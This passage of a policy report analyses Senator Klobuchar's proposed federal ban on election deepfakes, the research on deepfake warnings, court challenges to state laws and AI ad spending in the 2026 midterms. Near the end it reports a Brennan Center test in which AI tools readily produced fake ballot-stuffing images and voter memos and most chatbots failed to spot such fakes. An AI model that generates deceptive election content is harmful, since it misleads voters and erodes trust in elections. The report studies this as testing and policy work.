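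Her position on state laws moved further. In a 2024 floor speech, she told the Senate that "we cannot rely on a patchwork of State laws" covering about half the country. By December 2025 she counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes and called it essential to keep them. The two positions are compatible, because she wanted federal rules both times and the new threat was that the federal government would cancel state laws before writing any of its own. Defending state laws was still somewhat awkward for a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, whose 2025 version would have overridden most state laws on digital replicas. She answered in the op-ed that Congress could decide whether to override the states once strong federal standards existed.

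### Fakes that viewers know are fake

In the August op-ed, Klobuchar wrote that "studies have shown" that such videos leave people with "lasting negative views" of whoever appears in them, even when viewers realise the videos are fake. Researchers can test this claim. If she is right, a fake can hurt a candidate without deceiving anyone, and counts of deceived voters would miss part of the damage.

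The closest test appeared a few months later. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which people watched someone appear to confess. In the first two, American participants saw a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, of a fictional local official admitting he took a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. The third experiment, in Britain, had no such control group and used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

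Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes) and explained their answer. The table shows the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning about deepfakes | Fake, specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe (175 people) | not tested | not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
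| 2: bribe (275 people) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat (223 people) | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% | not tested |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of those who read it still relied on the video. The result held among people who said afterwards that they thought the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 such people gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. In the second experiment the gap was smaller, 0.43 against −0.29, among 47 people who had read either warning.

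One result from the first experiment supports part of Klobuchar's claim. The experiment also asked whether Carter was suited to public office, which is closer to a "negative view" than a judgment about a bribe is. People who had read the specific warning rated him clearly less suitable than the control group did (1.45 against 0.13 on a scale of unsuitability).

Participants answered right after watching, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. The people in the videos were also invented, so participants had only the video to go on when judging John Carter, whereas most people who saw the Klobuchar fake could weigh it against opinions they had held about her for years. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to judge. Those participants could have concluded that Carter was guilty without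 believing he was a real person.

A larger experiment has since repeated the main finding with a different kind of fake. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run. About 1,000 of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Warning viewers that the video had been flagged as a deepfake substantially lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. The politician did not appear in the fake, so the study bears more on false accusations than on videos like Klobuchar's. Like the earlier experiment, this one measured opinions immediately.

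There is less evidence about a real politician, and it is less favourable to her claim. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 people watched real and fake videos of Joe Biden and rated him before and after. How well they later remembered which videos were fake did not predict whether their opinion of him had changed. If being fooled had damaged Biden, opinions should have shifted more among people who mistook fakes for real videos. The test does not rule out that everyone's opinion changed by a similar amount, which is what Klobuchar's claim predicts.

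"Studies have shown" was therefore too strong for the op-ed's claim of a "lasting" effect, because these experiments did not test whether the effect lasts. Klobuchar told WCCO that a fake alters people's image of someone even when they know it is fake, which is a fair reading of the evidence for unfamiliar people and short periods.

The same evidence complicates her case for labels. The August op-ed said that federal rules "must at least include labeling requirements" for content substantially generated by AI, and she told WCCO that a label would at least let viewers know that a video was not real. But if a video still influences viewers who know it is fake, a label leaves some of the harm in place, and the person depicted has a stronger argument for removal. Labels can also do damage when platforms apply them wrongly, because a deepfake warning on a genuine recording of misconduct would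 benefit the politician in it. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the warning on a genuine recording of the confession in their second experiment, the share of participants who judged Carter guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

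## Whether the 2025 bills depend on what happened in 2024

Klobuchar's proposed ban, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (S. 1213, 2025), would let a candidate win a case without showing that a fake changed any votes. A court would consider what the fake shows and why someone distributed it. The bill contains no findings about 2024 or any other election. But lawmakers need a reason to restrict political speech, and one of the main reasons for this ban is weaker than it was before 2024.

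### What a candidate would have to prove

The ban covers authentic-looking images, audio and video made or altered with machine learning. Such a fake is deceptive if a reasonable person would wrongly believe that it accurately shows someone's appearance, speech or conduct. An altered recording is also deceptive if it would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the original would. A court would have to consider where the fake appeared, so the same clip might be lawful on a comedy account but unlawful in a campaign ad.

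The distributor must act "knowingly" and for the purpose of influencing an election or raising money. The wording leaves some doubt about people who share a convincing fake in good faith, since they know they are sharing a video but not that it is false. Courts often read "knowingly" to require knowledge of the facts that make an act illegal, which would protect these people. Senator Collins's office described the ban as applying to political ads and certain issue ads, but the text covers anyone who distributes a deceptive fake of a federal candidate for either purpose, including in an unpaid post.

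Only federal candidates can sue, and only over a fake that uses their voice or likeness or is about them. They can ask a court to stop its distribution, and that request takes priority over other cases. They can also claim damages and possibly legal fees from the distributor. They need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Satire and parody are exempt. Broadcasters may air a fake in genuine news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question, and newspapers and magazines may publish one if they state that it misrepresents the candidate. Because the ban would become part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, the Federal Election Commission could presumably enforce it too.

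The 2023 and 2025 versions of the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* have the same exemptions, remedies and standard of proof. The 2023 version also made every violation "defamation per se", a category in which courts can presume that a falsehood damaged someone's reputation. The 2025 version omits that clause, defines AI at more length and replaces "with the intent to" with "for the purpose of". Klobuchar may have made these changes while the Rules Committee was considering the first bill in 2024, so they are not evidence that the election results led her to revise it.

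The ban did not become law before the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met days before the vote discussed what states could do "with no federal law governing the use of AI in elections". There is no sign that Congress passed the guidelines bill either. It is unclear whether Klobuchar and Murkowski reintroduced the disclaimer bill, but the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) noted that no federal rule required AI disclaimers on political ads in September 2026. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Klobuchar, now governor-elect, will not be in the next Senate to reintroduce it.

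### Four fakes from 2024

Of four well-known fakes from the 2024 campaign, the ban would clearly have covered only the Biden robocall. Kramer used a cloned voice, and a listener could reasonably believe that Biden had recorded the message. Federal election law would also have weakened two of Kramer's defences in New Hampshire. It treats anyone who raises or spends more than $5,000 on a campaign as a candidate, whether or not they have filed in a particular state, and it counts a presidential preference primary as an election. Biden would still have had to prove that Kramer meant to influence the vote and not, as Kramer claimed, to warn the country about AI. A court order would have helped little, because the calls went out in a single evening.

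The ban would probably not have covered the parody of a Harris campaign ad that Klobuchar cited when she argued for new rules. Its maker labelled it a parody, and although Elon Musk reposted it without the label, the bill exempts parody with or without one. Harris could have argued that Musk's version passed for a real ad, but she would have had trouble proving by clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would think she had called herself "the ultimate diversity hire", as her cloned voice does in the video.

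In August 2024 Trump posted an AI image of a woman resembling Harris, seen from behind, addressing a crowd below a hammer and sickle. Harris could have sued as its subject even though it did not show her face. But the ban would probably not have covered the image, because few reasonable people would have taken it for a photograph of a real rally. A fake of Harris beside an embarrassing but believable guest would have been a stronger case. The ban is therefore poorly suited to stopping cartoonish fakes that stir up partisan animus, the harm Schiff had described.

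The Bucks County video purported to show someone tearing up mail ballots marked for Trump. Its makers probably staged the scene without AI, so the ban would not have applied. Even an AI version would have been hard to challenge, because no candidate appeared in it and Trump would have had to argue that he was its subject. A Russian network could also have ignored an American court's order.

### Arguments for the ban

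The argument that the ban would keep deepfakes of candidates from changing who wins or how many people vote assumes that such fakes could plausibly do so, that this danger justifies limiting speech, and that the ban would stop enough of them to reduce the danger. Klobuchar came close to this argument when she warned of upended elections, but she did not set it out step by step, so this version is a reconstruction.

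The 2024 findings weaken this argument the most. Researchers found no evidence that fakes had changed the presidential result, and the ban would not have covered most of the famous examples. Supporters can answer, as Warner did, that small local races are more vulnerable and that the tools have improved since. Both points are reasonable, but the ban covers only federal races. The point about better tools is a forecast, and most forecasters overestimated the damage in 2024.

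Klobuchar argues more directly that a fake injures the person depicted, and that this person should be able to stop it and claim compensation. She made this case for the ban in 2024, and her complaint about the fake video of herself follows the same reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on the election result, so the 2024 findings barely affect it. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with deepfake warnings give it some support.

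But this argument applies to far more people than the ban protects. A school principal suffers the same injury, as does a candidate for governor, and S. 1213 would not have protected Klobuchar in her own race in 2026. The NO FAKES Act fits the argument better because it would protect everyone. Still, one reason for a separate election law is that a candidate who wins a case after the vote has won it too late. S. 1213 would help with that by giving these cases priority in court.

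Klobuchar's call for rules that let people know what is real suggests another argument, that voters are entitled to judge candidates by the candidates' real words and actions. A convincing fake takes that ability away from everyone who believes it, including people who would have voted the same way anyway, so on this argument the law should protect them. Klobuchar presents knowing what is real as a goal. The stronger claim, that voters have a right to that knowledge whatever the consequences, is this report's reconstruction.

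This argument covers fewer people given the 2024 findings, because many of the fakes were jokes or reached few voters. But the findings do not refute the principle, since anyone who believed the Biden robocall was misinformed even though Biden won easily.

But the principle supports labels better than a ban, because a voter who knows that a video is fake already has the information in question. The Express Tribune (2026) cited research suggesting that disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters. That would be a more serious problem for a law meant to prevent persuasion than for one meant to tell voters what they are watching.

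### Arguments against it

Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, would remain legal under the ban. Gardner and Cleland (2026) argued in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, an opinion article published on the day of the midterms, that conduct that is lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it. They would punish a false robocall the same way whether its maker used a cloned voice or hired an actor. A supporter of the ban can reply that AI makes impersonation faster and easier for amateurs, and that a law can be useful without covering every kind of lie. This is a fair defence of a law meant to reduce the number of fakes, but it does not explain why voters fooled by an actor deserve less protection than voters fooled by software.

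Kapoor and Narayanan raised a different objection, that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. If people mostly seek out falsehoods that suit their views, removing some AI fakes will not change many minds. This weakens the argument from prevention, at least in polarised contests, but it applies less to fakes that give false instructions about how to vote. It also does not address the complaint of a candidate whose voice someone has cloned.

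The constitutional objection is the most serious threat to the ban because a court could strike the law down. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which involved a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally protects even lies. The maker of the Harris parody challenged California's election deepfake law, AB 2839, and a federal court suspended it in 2024 and permanently struck it down in 2025. According to Gardner and Cleland, the court found that the law was not narrow enough, that it covered parody and satire, and that answering false speech with more speech would restrict speech less. They report that Hawaii's law "met a similar fate" in January 2026.

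Minnesota's law, which bans AI deepfakes in political ads within 90 days of an election, has lasted longer. A federal judge declined to suspend it in January 2025, and X challenged it in a separate suit that April, but it was still in force in June 2026 (Selvig, 2026, *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*). Texas also still has its 2019 law, although a state appeals court struck down a broader provision next to it. Gardner and Cleland consider the Texas law a better model because it covers only fabricated videos distributed within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result. They concede that it has not faced a challenge like the one in California.

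S. 1213 is narrower than the California law in some ways. Only the affected candidate could sue under S. 1213, whereas almost anyone who received a fake could sue in California. The bill also exempts parody outright and sets a high standard of proof. But it does not expressly require an intent to deceive, and it has no time limit, even though the heading of its main section refers to media "prior to election". A time limit would help the bill in court, because a candidate has little chance to answer a fake that appears two days before a vote, whereas Harris had more than three months to answer the parody.

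The evidence from 2024 could matter in such a case even though no candidate would have to present it. In *Alvarez*, four justices wanted a direct causal link between a restriction on speech and the injury it was meant to prevent. A government lawyer who defended the ban as a way to stop AI from swinging elections would have little evidence from 2024 to offer. The lawyer would do better to describe the ban as a rule against impersonation, which Gardner and Cleland list among the narrow kinds of speech restriction that courts have long tolerated. They add that courts have generally been more receptive to disclosure rules than to bans, which favours the disclaimer bill.

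### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified AI ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports and having staff look for AI visuals. By October it had found 220 ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter.

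| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May (Wesleyan Media Project) | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September (Wesleyan Media Project) | at least 164 | just under $80 million |
| October (Xinhua) | 220 | over $137 million |
| 12 November (Deck) | not given | $187 million |

These totals include any ad generated or enhanced with AI, not only deepfakes. They are probably too low, since many uses of AI are hard to spot. Closer searching may explain part of the more than 3,000-fold increase since 2024, but hardly all of it. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads in the final count, which is likely to make it harder to win Republican votes for a ban.

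The Wesleyan Media Project found no disclaimer on 69% of the AI ads it had identified by September, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none. This supports the case for the disclaimer bill, because most sponsors did not label their ads voluntarily.

Some of the ads resembled what Klobuchar had warned about. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". S. 1213 could have covered it if a reasonable viewer would have taken the scene for real footage. A conservative nonprofit ran several AI ads that misrepresented the words and positions of the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, according to *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). But another ad that Xinhua described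 showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. That candidate could not have sued under S. 1213 because governor is a state office.

A dispute in Minnesota shows how hard it can be to apply a deepfake law during a campaign. In June a political action committee ran an ad with an altered photograph of Peggy Flanagan, a Democratic Senate candidate, holding out her hand in front of a pile of money. She called it an AI deepfake. The political analyst Blois Olson told Selvig that it was closer to the caricatures campaigns had used for decades. The ad appeared 68 days before the primary, within the 90 days the state's law covers, but Olson doubted that the courts could keep up with the campaign.

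The midterms therefore strengthen one part of the argument from prevention, because a lawmaker can no longer dismiss the ban on the ground that campaigns rarely use AI. But spending measures how much material campaigns paid to distribute, not how many voters believed it or changed their vote, and researchers do not appear to have published a study of either since the election. AI ads may also have replaced conventional attack ads that would have worked just as well. The 2026 elections show that Klobuchar was right to expect much more AI in campaigns, but not whether it changes results.

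The midterms also drew attention to fakes of the voting process. Gardner and Cleland, citing Los Angeles County's registrar, wrote that people used AI during California's June primary to manipulate footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. They said election officials now worried less about a fake candidate ad than about fake evidence of this kind. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested how easily people could make such fakes. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool the center tried produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, even ones they had generated.

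Klobuchar's ban would do little about such images because they usually depict no candidate. They can still reduce trust, and election offices have to respond to them. This is a reason for the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act whether or not a deepfake changed a vote in 2024. In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, officials worry mainly about inaccurate AI content and damage to public trust. Many also lack the time and skills to use AI tools well.

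Federal guidelines might meet some of that need, but distrust of the federal government is now an obstacle. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said in August that the federal government had withdrawn much of the training and information sharing it used to offer election offices (in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). He thought many officials would refuse federal money even if Congress restored it. Those officials could also ignore voluntary guidelines.
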